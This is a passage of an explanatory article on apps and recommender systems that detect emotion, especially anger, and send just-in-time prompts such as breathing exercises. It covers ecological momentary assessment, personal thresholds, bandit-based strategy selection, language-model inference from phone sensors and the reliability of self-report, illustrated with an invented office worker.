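# Recommender systems that respond to emotion in real time: momentary assessment, timed prompts and unsolicited advice

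## What is a system that responds to emotion as it happens?

Some software on phones, watches and workplace computers asks people several times a day how they feel, or estimates it from signals such as heart rate, and then suggests something to do about it, such as a breathing exercise or another way of looking at a quarrel. Psychologists developed many of these systems for research and treatment, mostly to address stress, low mood, anxiety or health habits, and much less often anger. They are a kind of recommender system, a program that chooses which of many possible items to show a person. Unlike film or shopping recommenders, they base the choice on a feeling that may pass within the hour, and they often make suggestions without being asked.

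Ruth, an invented user, handles claims for an insurance company and has a mood app on her phone. Six times during the working day, the phone buzzes and shows one question: how irritated are you right now, from 0 to 100? Most of her answers are under 40. At 11:40 one Tuesday, she has just read an email, copied to her manager, in which a colleague blames her for a late payment. The phone buzzes and she drags the slider to 84. The app is set to show a two-minute breathing exercise after any answer above 80, so one appears at once. She more or less does it. At 13:15 she answers the next question with 45.

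That exchange contains the whole loop. The app measures (the slider), infers (84 means Ruth is angry enough for help to be worth offering), chooses (breathing rather than a walk or no prompt), prompts, and measures again. The inference looks easy here because Ruth reported the feeling herself. It would be much harder if the app relied on a watch that reads her pulse instead, since stairs and coffee also raise a pulse. The drop from 84 to 45 does not show that the breathing helped, because irritation about an email often fades by lunchtime anyway. To find out whether it helped, a researcher has to compare moments with a prompt to similar moments without one.

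### EMA, EMI and JITAI

Ruth's six daily questions are an example of what researchers call ecological momentary assessment (EMA), in which people answer repeated short questions about their current or very recent state during daily life. "Ecological" means only that people are assessed in their ordinary surroundings and not in a laboratory. In the 1970s, before the term existed, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and colleagues gave people pagers and had them write down what they were doing and feeling whenever the pager went off. They called this experience sampling, and many researchers still use that label for much the same method. Asking people in the moment relies less on memory. If the app asked Ruth on Friday how angry she had been that week, she would have to recall how she felt on Tuesday, and what had happened since could distort her answer. *Mobile-based ecological momentary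 assessment and intervention*, a survey of the research literature, lists reduced recall bias as one of the method's strengths.

An ecological momentary intervention (EMI) adds a brief exercise or piece of advice that reaches the person in daily life, often right after an EMA. According to the scoping review *Ecological momentary interventions for mental health* (2021), Patrick and colleagues coined the phrase in 2005, in a paper about cancer communication. They imagined messages that would depend on a person's EMA answers and perhaps on their surroundings. The review quotes a later definition by Kristin Heron and Joshua Smyth, "treatments that are provided to people during their everyday lives". This definition doesn't require a measurement, so a reminder to reflect at eight every evening is also an EMI. Ruth's app belongs to a narrower group of EMIs, in which the person's own answers trigger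 the support. *Smartphone-Delivered Ecological Momentary Interventions Based on Ecological Momentary Assessments* (Dao, De Cocker and colleagues, 2021) reviews this group for health behaviours.

A just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI) is an EMI whose timing or content changes with the person's measured state and situation. Inbal Nahum-Shani and colleagues worked out the framework in the mid-2010s. Henry, Blay-Tofey and colleagues (2025), in *Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions to Promote Behavioral Health*, list six parts that define one, and it is easy to fill them in for Ruth:

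- The distal outcome, an effect over weeks or months, might be fewer bad days at work by the spring.
- The proximal outcome, an effect within minutes or hours, is lower irritation by the next question.
- The tailoring variable, the measurement on which the choice depends, is the number on the slider.
- The decision point, the moment at which the system chooses whether to prompt and with what, comes each time she answers.
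- The decision rule is "above 80, show the exercise".
- The intervention options are breathing or nothing.

The app adapts very little. In *EMI vs JITAI*, a page for the study platform m-Path, the psychologist Dejonckheere gives almost the same rule as an example of an EMI with fixed logic: when stress is above 80, a relaxation exercise appears, and the same trigger usually leads to the same exercise. At 11:40, a JITAI would check whether Ruth had already been given an exercise that morning, whether she was about to go into a meeting, and whether breathing had helped the last three times or she had swiped it away. At any decision point, it can choose not to intervene. If her calendar showed a call at 11:45, it might stay silent and offer something else at noon.

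The literature draws this distinction less sharply. Under Henry and colleagues' criteria, support must come when the person needs it and draw on information that varies with time or context, so an app that reacts to a slider could arguably qualify. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* treats Heron and Smyth's "individually and dynamically-tailored" EMIs as a similar design under another name. A trial of "a JITAI" may have tested one threshold and one exercise, so readers need to check what rule the system followed.

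A JITAI also doesn't need sensors. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, a scoping review, covered 62 JITAIs for behaviours such as physical activity, diet, substance use and gambling. Of these, 55% relied on self-report alone to tailor the support, and 13 used only passive monitoring, which collects data without asking the person anything. Most of the work was at an early stage, with 71% of the JITAIs being tested for feasibility, acceptability or usability.

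### Five ways to change an emotion

The breathing exercise is an attempt to regulate Ruth's anger. Emotion regulation means trying to change which emotion one has, how strong it is or how one shows it. Much of the field still uses the process model from Gross (1998), *The Emerging Field of Emotion Regulation*, in which an emotion unfolds in steps. A situation arises, the person attends to some aspect of it and gives that aspect a meaning, and the meaning sets off a response in feeling, body and behaviour. People can intervene at any point, and Gross sorts their ways of doing so into five families according to where they intervene.

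Ruth could have left her inbox closed until the afternoon, knowing what this colleague's morning emails are like (situation selection). She could ring him and agree on a correction to send to the manager (situation modification). She could concentrate on a difficult claim instead (attentional deployment). She could decide that he is panicking about a mistake of his own, and feel something closer to pity (cognitive change). Or she could let the anger come and then breathe slowly or keep her face still (response modulation).

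Reading the email as panic is reappraisal, which means changing an emotion by interpreting the situation differently. *Emotion Regulation in Everyday Life*, by Gross, Richards and John, gives a similar example, in which someone takes a nasty remark as a sign of the speaker's insecurity. Gross cites a 1997 study by Stemmler in which reappraisal reduced people's bodily reactions while an experimenter verbally harassed them.

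The breathing exercise comes at the other end of the sequence, since Gross counts relaxation as response modulation. It acts on Ruth after the anger has begun, and it changes nothing about the email, the colleague or the manager. Hiding anger is also response modulation, but in the experiments that Gross and colleagues summarise, suppressing the outward signs of a negative emotion did not relieve the feeling, increased cardiovascular activation and worsened memory for social information. Those results do not carry over to slow breathing, which is a different act. But Ruth could easily take a prompt that amounts to little more than "calm down" as an instruction to suppress her anger.

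People often regulate anger without an app. Gross and colleagues interviewed 91 young adults, 70 of them women, about one occasion in the past week or two when they had tried to alter an emotion. Anger, which included feeling "mad" or "irritated", was the most common target, at 23% of episodes. Across all emotions, 53% of episodes involved response modulation, 39% a shift of attention and 33% a change of thinking, while choosing a situation and modifying one appeared in one episode each. Only 2% involved changing a physiological response, which is a large part of the purpose of a breathing exercise, and 98% took place with other people present. The evidence is limited because each person recalled only one episode, and people may choose or modify situations without noticing. Still, the interviewees mostly described using their facial expressions and thoughts to regulate emotion around other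 people, whereas a phone exercise requires two minutes alone.

It is also unclear whether Ruth's anger needs regulating. Gross deliberately did not assume that regulation is good or bad, because the detachment that lets a surgeon work can also help a soldier dehumanise an enemy. People learn from their emotions how their dealings with others are going, and Ruth's anger may well be accurate, because the email was unfair. *Ecological momentary intervention to enhance emotion regulation in healthcare workers via smartphone*, the plan for a trial among hospital and other health staff, likewise holds that no strategy is adaptive or maladaptive in itself.

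In 1998 Gross reserved the term "emotion regulation" for what people do to their own emotions. He thought it unfortunate that other writers also used it for influencing someone else's, since the motives and goals may be quite different. McRae and Gross (2020), in *Emotion Regulation*, define it more widely, as attempts to influence emotions "in ourselves or others". They also set the five families within a series of stages: a person identifies a need for regulation, selects a strategy, carries it out and monitors whether it worked. Ruth does all four when she calms herself down, but when the app prompts her, the software identifies the need, selects the strategy and does much of the monitoring, while she carries out the breathing.

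### Matching a mood, changing it, or suggesting a strategy

Treatment apps are a small part of the software that uses a person's emotion to recommend something. If Ruth's 84 went to a music service designed to match her mood, it might play something loud and furious. A service designed to change her mood would play slow piano. A strategy recommender would instead suggest that she breathe, take a walk or reread the email as something a frightened man wrote.

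*A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025), which covers 207 papers, includes examples of both musical approaches. Flow Moods, a feature of the streaming service Deezer, suits the listener's mood by building a personal playlist around one of six moods that the listener selects. Other recommendations aim to change a mood, such as calming content after a stressful event or something amusing for a person who is sad. The survey sorts systems by the kind of state they work with (attitudes, emotions, moods or a mixture) rather than by whether they suit or change a mood. In its general scheme, a recommender ranks items higher when they align with the user's current state or long-term tendencies.

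Verma, Islam and colleagues (2024) argue in *Empathic Responding for Digital Interpersonal Emotion Regulation via Content Recommendation* that existing recommenders mainly match content to a person's current emotion and do little to help them move to one they would prefer. Their own system, trained on Reddit activity, recommends text meant to work as an empathic response. People in their user study preferred it to content based on distraction or avoidance. This preference does not establish that the content made them feel better, and the finding is not specific to anger.

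Ameko, Boukhechba and colleagues (2020) built an early recommender of emotion regulation strategies, described in *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions*. They used phone data from 114 people with high social anxiety and a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which option gives the best immediate result in each kind of situation. They describe it as the first treatment recommender for emotion regulation. It learned offline, from existing records, and addressed social anxiety rather than anger.

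These purposes need different tests. A service that matches moods succeeds if Ruth keeps listening, even if she stays furious. When Verma and colleagues compare earlier systems, the usual merits they list for music and film recommenders are user satisfaction and accuracy, neither of which measures whether anyone calmed down. A service that changes moods has to show that her irritation fell. A strategy recommender has to get her to make an effort when she may have little energy to spare, and a good one might leave her able to manage the next email without it.

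All of them have the same problem, because the slider doesn't distinguish emotion from mood. Hasan and Bunescu complain that designers treat the two as the same. In the typology they adopt, anger is an emotion, which is short, intense and set off by something specific, while irritability is a mood, which is longer and more diffuse. An answer of 84 could mean either. If Ruth is angry about the email, ringing her colleague might help, but if she is irritable because she slept badly, there is nobody to ring.

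### Agreeing in January, asking on Tuesday

Unsolicited advice is a suggestion that the person did not request at that moment, even if they agreed earlier to receive prompts. Ruth installed the app herself and ticked a box allowing it to send her exercises. She had agreed in general to some questions and an occasional suggestion, but at 11:40 on Tuesday, with the email open in front of her, she did not ask for an exercise. Earlier permission makes an interruption fair, but it doesn't make it welcome. A man who tells a friend in January to stop him whenever he starts talking about his ex-wife may still snap at the friend for doing so in June.

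*A Gambling Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention (GamblingLess: In-The-Moment)*, a trial protocol, describes JITAIs as "push" interventions, in which an algorithm decides when and how to give support. It contrasts them with "pull" interventions, which people start when they feel they need support. Dejonckheere points out that meditation apps such as Calm and Headspace are mostly pull interventions. EMIs can be either, since Dejonckheere also includes cases where a participant opens the app after a craving, so the term "EMI" in a study's title does not show whether anyone asked for the advice.

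If Ruth taps a button marked "help me calm down", she has asked for help. If she answers a question about irritation and an exercise appears, the exercise is unsolicited, because reporting a feeling is different from wanting someone to fix it. The exercise is also unsolicited if a watch infers anger from her pulse and suggests it, and in that case she hasn't even reported a feeling. In a halfway case, the app offers an exercise without being asked and she taps yes, so the offer is unsolicited but the exercise is requested.

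Consent at enrolment is also a poor guide to receptivity, which is how willing and able a person is to take in and use support at a given moment. Ruth may like the exercises in general but have no use for one while her manager is standing at her desk. And if the company had put the app on everyone's phone, staff might have wondered how a refusal would be received, so their consent would be weak evidence that they wanted the questions, let alone the advice.

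## How does the system decide when to prompt and what to suggest?

Ruth's app shows the breathing exercise when the value it checks is above 80, a rule its designers wrote before she installed it. To write even that rule, they had to decide what they wanted for her in the long run, what an exercise should change within the hour, how often to check, what to measure and what to offer. These decisions are the other five parts of a JITAI, and a mistake in any of them carries through to the rule.

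### From the goal to the rule

The distal outcome comes first, because the other parts serve it. The systematic review *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* reports that in mental health it is typically the main clinical outcome. To be usable, it needs a measure and a date. In MARS, a smoking trial that *Missing data in microrandomized trials* uses as its example, the distal outcome is seven consecutive days without smoking by week 12. "Fewer bad days at work by the spring" would need to be made just as specific, perhaps as no more than one day a week with an answer above 80 during the last two weeks of March.

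Designers expect changes in the proximal outcome to add up to a change in the distal one. In MARS, the proximal outcome is whether the person used a self-regulation strategy in the past hour, which is a behavior rather than a feeling. Ruth's app could likewise count finished breathing exercises, but it would then record a success at 11:45 on Tuesday even if she was still seething. Her irritation rating at the next question is a harder test but a noisier one, because the next email also moves the slider.

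Decision points in MARS come every two hours while the person is awake, which limits how timely any help can be. If Ruth answers at 9:40 and 11:40 and the row breaks out at 9:50, the app has no record of it until nearly two hours later, when she may have calmed down or already sent a reply she regrets. A watch could supply a decision point every minute, which would remove the delay but also create hundreds of chances a day to interrupt her for no good reason.

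The tailoring variable in MARS is self-reported stress. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* also gives heart rate and the weather as examples. A variable is worth measuring for tailoring only if the best option depends on it. If two minutes of breathing helped Ruth as much at 30 as at 84, the app would have no reason to wait for 84. Designers often assume that the best time to help someone is when they are most distressed, but that assumption needs testing.

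The intervention options in MARS are a low-effort strategy, a more demanding one, and no prompt. The last option is easy to forget because nobody has to design it, but every exercise has to do better than no prompt. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveys software agents that offer help unasked, and treats silence, asking, assisting and acting as one set of choices. The system then compares any help with the value of staying silent, which includes the chance to look again later. Asking might suit Ruth because a question like "Do you want something for that?" leaves the decision with her, though it still interrupts her.

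The decision rule combines these elements in if-then statements. For example, if irritation is above 80 and no meeting starts within ten minutes, the system shows a breathing exercise; otherwise it does nothing. Researchers can set a threshold or learn the rule from data about what worked. More recently, some have had a language model weigh the evidence for each decision.

### Fixed and personal thresholds

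Suppose Tom uses the same app as Ruth. Over two weeks, Ruth's answers average 30, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of 16. Tom's answers average 72, with a standard deviation of 10. One afternoon Ruth answers 62 and Tom answers 82. With a fixed cut-off of 80, Tom gets the exercise and Ruth doesn't.

Now suppose the app prompts whenever an answer is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the person's own average. Ruth's cut-off is 30 + 1.5 × 16 = 54, and Tom's is 72 + 1.5 × 10 = 87. This time Ruth gets the exercise, because her 62 is two standard deviations above her average. Tom doesn't, because his 82 is only one standard deviation above his.

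The personal rule makes sense if Tom just uses the slider differently, so that a 72 from him means the same as a 30 from Ruth. But he may really be angry all day, and the designer cannot tell which is true from the slider alone. If he is, the rule treats his constant anger as normal and the app does not prompt him, although he may need help more than Ruth does. A designer could add a second condition, such as prompting anyone above 90.

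Bögemann, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering just-in-time adaptive interventions*, tried a personal threshold on a large scale. They recruited 215 students aged 18 to 27 in Berlin, Mainz, Nijmegen, Tel Aviv and Warsaw, all with raised levels of internalizing problems such as anxiety and low mood, and analysed data from 176. The students first went through an ordinary week of ten short questionnaires a day, without exams or deadlines, while wearing a wristband that measured heart rate, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) and movement. This calibration week gave the researchers each student's usual range. In three later weeks, one a month, the system calculated a stress score after each questionnaire:

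1. It averaged the answers about feeling irritated, anxious, insecure and sad, and separately those about feeling happy, satisfied and relaxed, with the happy ones reversed.
2. It expressed both results as distances from the student's own calibration average, in standard deviations, and averaged them.
3. It did the same with four measures of heart rate and skin conductance from the ten minutes before the questionnaire.
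4. It subtracted the part of the bodily score that the student's movement would predict, since walking upstairs also raises the pulse.
5. It averaged the questionnaire score and the corrected bodily score.

If Ruth wore the wristband, her questionnaire score at 11:40 might be 1.4 and her bodily score 1.0. She has just climbed the stairs, and in her calibration week that much movement was associated with a bodily score of 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 from her bodily score leaves 0.4, so her stress score is (1.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.9. If that is above her threshold, say 0.3, the system sends an exercise.

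The researchers set the threshold so that 40% of a student's completed calibration questionnaires would count as stressful. They chose 40% to deliver about three exercises a day, assuming students answered seven of ten daily questionnaires. They wanted regular practice even in calm weeks, so a "stressful" moment here means one in the upper part of that student's normal range. Each evening, the system moved the threshold by 0.01 if the student had received more or fewer than three exercises that day. The designers capped exercises at four a day.

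Each exercise took two or three minutes and arrived about 20 minutes after the start of the questionnaire. Half the students described a recent bad event and typed three ways of reappraising it. The others imagined something pleasant they expected to happen in the next few hours. These exercises were unsolicited, but students could also start one themselves.

Students answered about 43% of the questionnaires. The system triggered an exercise after 43% of those answered, and students completed 43% of the triggered exercises. A week with 60 scheduled questionnaires led to about four completed triggered exercises. Because students answered far fewer questionnaires than the planners had expected, the system sent only 1.6 exercises a day instead of three. The share of questionnaires answered fell from 55% in the calibration week to 36% in the last week.

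The nightly adjustment was unnecessary. When Bögemann and colleagues simulated the system without it, the number of exercises fell only from 1.61 to 1.55 a day. They also found that negative feelings, heart rate and skin conductance were higher at triggered moments than at other moments, but the system had used those measures to choose the moments, so this confirms only that the software followed its rule. One calibration week seemed adequate for the questionnaires but less so for the wristband, because skin conductance varied more from week to week within one student than between students.

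The study was about stress, and anger plays a small part in its score. Irritation is one of four answers that make up half of the questionnaire score, which is half of the total. A student who was furious but not anxious, insecure or sad could easily have stayed below the threshold. Pressing a button on the wristband to report stress would have triggered an exercise whatever the score, but 146 of the 176 students never pressed it in the ten-minute windows that counted. They also started only 0.58 exercises a week on their own, apart from those at bedtime, so a system that waits for people to ask would have delivered very few.

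Better timing can matter a great deal when the need is easy to define. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, gave 32 people difficult factual questions and offered unasked explanations from a language model when skin conductance and mouse movements suggested that they were struggling. The system learned each person's patterns and adjusted its threshold accordingly. Compared with help at random times or with a threshold adjusted in the wrong direction, well-timed help raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 62% and reduced the share of missed occasions for help from 50.9% to 22.9%. No condition used one fixed threshold for everybody, so the experiment supports good timing more directly than personal thresholds. It also concerned difficulty rather than emotion. A factual question has a right answer, so an explanation can plainly help, but it is less clear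 that a breathing exercise helps after an unfair email.

### Learning which suggestion works

A threshold determines when to prompt, but not whether to suggest breathing, a walk or a second look at the email. Designers can set the rules for that choice by hand and correct them later. The recommender in *Mobile Sensing and Support for People With Depression*, a 2016 pilot trial, started with assumptions about depressed people in general, for example that less than 30 minutes of walking on a weekday was low and more than 14 hours at home was high. It used hand-set weights to match suggestions to these patterns, then adjusted the assumptions to each person's actual behavior.

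A contextual bandit makes such corrections more systematically. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to find out which pays best while playing. *Automated Personalized Goal Setting for Individual Exercise Behavior*, a trial protocol, sets out the usual terms. The context is what the system knows at the decision point, such as where Ruth is and how irritated she feels. The action is the option it picks. The reward is a number, here between 0 and 1, for how well things went afterwards, and the policy is the rule that assigns an action to each context. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average reward.

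The system has to try options that don't currently look best, because it can't learn whether walking helps Ruth at work if it never suggests a walk there. Some of these trials will be bad suggestions to a person who is already upset. Ameko and colleagues point out that such experimentation can be slow, expensive and in some cases unethical, so they used existing records to train their system. However, those records only show the results of what people did, not what would have happened if they had followed a different suggestion from the new policy instead.

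Five invented records from Ruth illustrate how researchers work around this problem. The new policy is "reappraise at work, walk at home". The probability *p* is how often someone in the same situation makes the choice Ruth made, and the reward *r* is how well that choice worked.

| Record | Place | What Ruth did | *p* | *r* | Same as policy? | Inverse-propensity term | Predicted reward of policy's choice | Doubly robust term |
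|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work | Reappraised | 0.50 | 0.6 | Yes | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | Work | Breathed | 0.50 | 0.4 | No | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Work | Reappraised | 0.50 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | Home | Walked | 0.25 | 0.9 | Yes | 3.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | Home | Breathed | 0.75 | 0.3 | No | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average | | | | 0.52 | | 1.12 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The inverse-propensity estimator uses only the records in which Ruth happened to do what the policy recommends, and gives extra weight to rare choices. With *n* records, and *m* equal to 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the estimated value of the policy is

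V = (1/*n*) Σ *m* × *r* / *p*

The walk at home counts four times because people in that situation walk only a quarter of the time, so its one record also represents the walks that nobody took. Its term is 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6. The average over all five records is (1.2 + 0 + 0.8 + 3.6 + 0) / 5 = 1.12, which is higher than any reward can be. Such errors tend to cancel out over thousands of records, but with few records, or very rare choices, one good walk can determine the result.

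A researcher could avoid this by fitting a model that predicts the reward of each action in each context and averaging its predictions for the policy's choices. This direct method gives 0.58 here. It is steadier, but if the model is wrong, the answer is wrong too. The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction *q* and uses the matching records to correct it:

V = (1/*n*) Σ [ *q* + *m* × (*r* − *q*) / *p* ]

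For the walk at home, the model predicted 0.7 and the reward was 0.9, so the term is 0.7 + (0.9 − 0.7) / 0.25 = 1.5. When Ruth did something else, the term is just the model's prediction. The average of the terms is 0.74. The method is named for its ability to give the right answer in large samples as long as either the probabilities or the predictions are right. But it assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the choice and the result.

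Ameko and colleagues applied these methods to data from 114 socially anxious people. For five weeks, a phone app asked them up to six times a day how they felt, where they were, who was with them and which of 19 strategies they had used to change their emotions. In an offline comparison, policies learned with the doubly robust method scored higher than the baseline approaches. The researchers dropped 7,617 of the 12,742 completed surveys because the person had not tried to change their emotions. That was reasonable for comparing strategies, but it removed most of the data a system could have used to learn when to leave people alone.

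In 2022, members of the group published a second analysis of the same 114 people. They compared the learned policy with random recommendations, with always recommending reappraisal, and with what people had actually done. The learned policy did not come first when they grouped strategies into categories from an earlier meta-analysis, but it beat the other three when they considered the ten most common strategies separately. They suggest that categories can hide differences that matter in a particular situation. This is plausible because an hour of difficult claims and an hour of videos would both distract Ruth but leave her in different states by the end of the afternoon. However, both analyses compared predicted rewards, and no participant received a recommendation.

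The people in these records chose their own strategies, which makes the results hard to apply to advice. Ruth may breathe slowly when she is mildly annoyed and ring her sister when she is furious. Slow breathing would then look better in the records than ringing her sister, but only because mild annoyance passes sooner. The estimators can correct for this only to the extent that the app measured her anger and whatever else influenced her choice.

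Even a perfect estimate of what reappraisal does for people who choose it would not give the effect of telling them to reappraise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth's irritation falls by 20 points when she decides to see the email differently. When the app suggests it, she does it one time in four, and the other three times the interruption adds 3 points. The average effect of the prompt is then a fall of 0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 3 = 2.75 points. The effect of advice includes refusal, half-hearted effort and annoyance, which records of self-chosen strategies don't contain.

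Verma and colleagues also trained their recommender offline. Its bandit chose between empathic responding, distraction, avoidance, expression and relaxation. They tested three algorithms by replay, which runs each algorithm through old records and credits it only where its choice matches the content the person actually saw. This test is fair when people were shown content at random. Reddit users largely pick what they read, so the test has a problem similar to the one with self-chosen strategies.

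*Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (Sahu, Sneh and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-week live deployment of LogMe, an Android app, with 70 students in India. Once an hour between 7 am and 8 pm, the app prompted students to report what they were doing and whether they were alone, then suggested one of 16 activities, such as neck rolls, a short walk or writing down a worry. Students answered "yes" (counted as a reward of 1), "no" (0) or "yes, but not feasible right now" (0.5).

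LogMe picked its suggestions by Thompson sampling. For each activity in each situation, the algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for the reward, which is wide at first and narrows as answers come in. At each decision point it draws one value at random from every range and suggests the activity with the highest draw. This is usually an activity with a good record, but a little-tried one has a wide range and sometimes gets the highest draw, so the algorithm keeps exploring. Sahu and colleagues set the starting values by asking 19 other students which activities would be feasible in which situations, and removed any pairing below 0.4. A breathing exercise during a lecture started at 0.84 and a walk during a lecture at 0.05.

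Students responded to 8,162 of 10,687 notifications, and the average reward was above 0.5 in every situation. This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers had already removed the least feasible suggestions, and a fixed value of 0.5 is a less demanding test than comparing learned with random selection, as the AI4U trial did. More importantly, the reward measured only stated willingness. Students knew that they didn't have to do the activity, and LogMe did not record whether they did it or felt any better. The JITAI's distal outcome was likewise whether the app could suggest things that students were willing to do, rather than a change in their mental health.

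### Language models that inspect the sensor data

Bandits and thresholds both use variables chosen in advance. A language model can examine the data more freely, for example by checking whether a short night's sleep was unusual for this person before drawing conclusions from it. In *PULSE*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses a language model this way for cancer survivors, many of whom live with anxiety or depression. They wanted to address what they call the diary paradox, in which people may fail to answer questions at some of the moments when they could use help. Ruth, for example, is unlikely to stop in the middle of an argument with her colleague to answer a question on a slider.

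PULSE gives a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight tools for querying phone data. They can return a daily summary, a timeline, data from one kind of sensor or raw events, and compare a measurement with the person's own average for that time of day. They can also retrieve the person's earlier answers about wanting and being available for support, similar days from the person's past, and similar cases from other people, including how those people felt. Ordinary code does the counting and averaging because language models are unreliable at it. The model usually makes 6 to 12 queries and takes 30 to 90 seconds before it predicts, among other things, whether the person wants to change how they feel and whether they are available for an intervention.

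Wang and colleagues tested it on records from an earlier study in which cancer survivors answered three surveys a day for five weeks. They randomly selected 50 people, who had completed 4,112 surveys in total. They compared letting the model choose its own queries with giving it a fixed summary to answer from in one go. They also compared results with and without the short diary entry that the person had just written. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the shares of "yes" and "no" cases that the system gets right, so guessing scores 0.5.

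| How the model received the data | Current diary entry? | Wants to change emotion | Available for an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed summary | No | 0.507 | 0.542 |
| Own queries | No | 0.651 | 0.713 |
| Fixed summary | Yes | 0.655 | 0.552 |
| Own queries | Yes | 0.743 | 0.722 |

With a fixed summary and no diary entry, the language model did barely better than guessing. It did clearly better when it could query the data, and a majority vote over seven runs of the fixed-summary prompt did not match that result. But the model that made its own queries also had access to more information, including comparisons with the person's baseline, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from choosing which data to use. A much simpler method, a standard classifier trained on the text of diary entries, reached about 0.68 for predicting the desire to change emotion and 0.60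 for availability, so PULSE's advantage over it was moderate for the first and larger for the second.

The condition without a diary entry was also easier than real nonresponse, because the researchers withheld entries that people had written and PULSE still had access to earlier answers. When people really don't respond, they may have left the phone in another room, which would make the sensor data worse too. Each prediction used about 88,000 tokens (pieces of text) of input, so the test covered 50 of the 399 people. Of those 50, 90% were women and 94% were White, and their average age was 53.

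PULSE predicted what people had already reported and never sent anyone a prompt. Wang and colleagues say that good predictions don't establish that acting on them would help. Tang and colleagues likewise conclude that an agent's accuracy on stored data does not by itself predict benefit in use. PULSE's main scores also concern broad positive and negative feelings and the wish to change them, not anger.

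The companion agent in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) chose what to suggest to real users, picking among four of Gross's five families of strategies according to context. Average improvement in mood within a session ranged from 0.37 points for shifting attention to 0.67 for changing the situation, but the differences were no larger than chance would produce. The families may work about equally well, or the agent may have used each one where it suited, which would also even out the averages. Distinguishing between these explanations would require randomly assigning strategies in similar situations.

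### Need and receptivity

The system has to estimate both whether Ruth needs help and whether she is receptive to a prompt. She can't use an exercise while her manager is at her desk, however angry she is, but a system that estimates only her need will prompt her then anyway. Estimating only her receptivity would lead to repeated prompts on Sunday afternoon, when she has time for an exercise but nothing to be angry about. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* similarly distinguishes being at risk from being receptive, and Tang and colleagues treat need and interruptibility as separate hidden states that an agent has to infer.

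The PULSE scores support estimating whether people want to change their emotion separately from whether they are available. When the model could make its own queries, adding the diary entry raised its score for wanting to change emotion by 0.092, but its score for availability by only 0.010. Wang and colleagues offer a plausible reason: people write about what upset them, while the time, their movements and their phone use are better indicators of whether they are free. A single combined score would hide the fact that the same information can be valuable for one estimate and nearly useless for the other.

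Wang and colleagues' system would count a moment as an opening for help only if the person both wanted to feel different and was available. That condition is sensible but demanding. If PULSE recognised each "yes" as often as its balanced accuracy suggests, and its errors on the two judgements were unrelated, it would detect about 54% (0.743 × 0.722) of the moments when both were true. This is only a rough estimate, because Wang and colleagues did not test the combination.

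Sahu and colleagues divide receptivity into acceptance, whether the person engages with the prompt, and feasibility, whether they can act on it where they are. Someone who answers "yes, but not feasible right now" accepts the prompt but can't act on it yet, so an app could offer the same thing later. In the study's data, students were more willing to do the suggested activities while walking or eating. Willingness is therefore a flawed reward on its own, because an algorithm that maximizes it would learn to send its suggestions at lunch, when Ruth may be perfectly calm.

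Strong emotion may also make people less receptive to help when they need it more, which would be a serious problem for systems that respond to anger. Bögemann and colleagues found that students began the exercise on average 14 minutes after finishing the questionnaire that triggered it, and took this as a sign that high stress did not delay them. But that average can include only students who started an exercise, so it would not show whether the most upset students ignored the prompt. Most triggered exercises were not completed.

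People who want to feel different may also not want advice. A participant in the companion agent study said that "sometimes you just want something to listen to you" and found solutions overwhelming at such times. The same person thought that anyone could take a minute to step aside, but might not have time for a walk. PULSE's two questions would not detect the first concern, because someone can want to be less angry, have ten minutes free, and still not want a phone to suggest how.

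## How accurately can a system tell that someone is angry?

The simplest way to detect anger is to ask people to rate their own on a slider, and researchers usually judge other methods by how well they agree with such ratings. Some researchers use a different standard, such as an observer's report that a person lashed out, or strangers' judgements that a recorded voice sounds angry. A system can do well by one standard and badly by another, because people may hide anger, raise their voices without feeling angry, or sit still while furious. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless readers know whose judgement was treated as correct.

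### Self-report

With a slider, the system doesn't have to infer a feeling from a bodily signal, but the readings still contain errors. Ruth may move the slider carelessly, or take "irritated" to mean something milder than "angry". Suppose her answers scatter around her true level with a standard deviation of 8 points. If her true irritation is 76, she will still answer above 80 about 31% of the time and get an exercise even though her true level is below the threshold. If it is 84, she will answer 80 or less just as often and get no exercise.

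Researchers can't measure the random error in someone's reported irritation by asking again an hour later, because the irritation may really have changed. *Assessing the reliability of single-item momentary affective measurements in experience sampling* (2022) proposes repeating an emotion question at random within the same questionnaire, and concludes that ignoring measurement error in single items is a problem. Song et al. defend measuring an emotion with a single item in studies with many repeated measurements, partly because people tire of long questionnaires and start giving uniform answers. Both positions are reasonable, because random errors largely cancel out when a researcher averages hundreds of answers, but an app that reacts to one answer gets the full error.

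Figures for a whole questionnaire can make a single question look more reliable than it is. In *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood*, Rohde, Homan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 questions, including "I feel irritated", on 93 stressed Swiss students. The set had an alpha of 0.88, meaning that answers to the questions tended to move together. But alpha does not show how reliable the irritation question is by itself, and the analysis mixed differences between students with changes within each student.

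In *Anger instability and aggression in Borderline Personality Disorder*, Neukel, Bullenkamp and colleagues (2022) instead asked ten questions about anger at each prompt, including "I could blow up with anger". This gives a steadier measure of anger, but the full questionnaire took two to three minutes, and they sent it only three times a day.

### Why arousal is not anger

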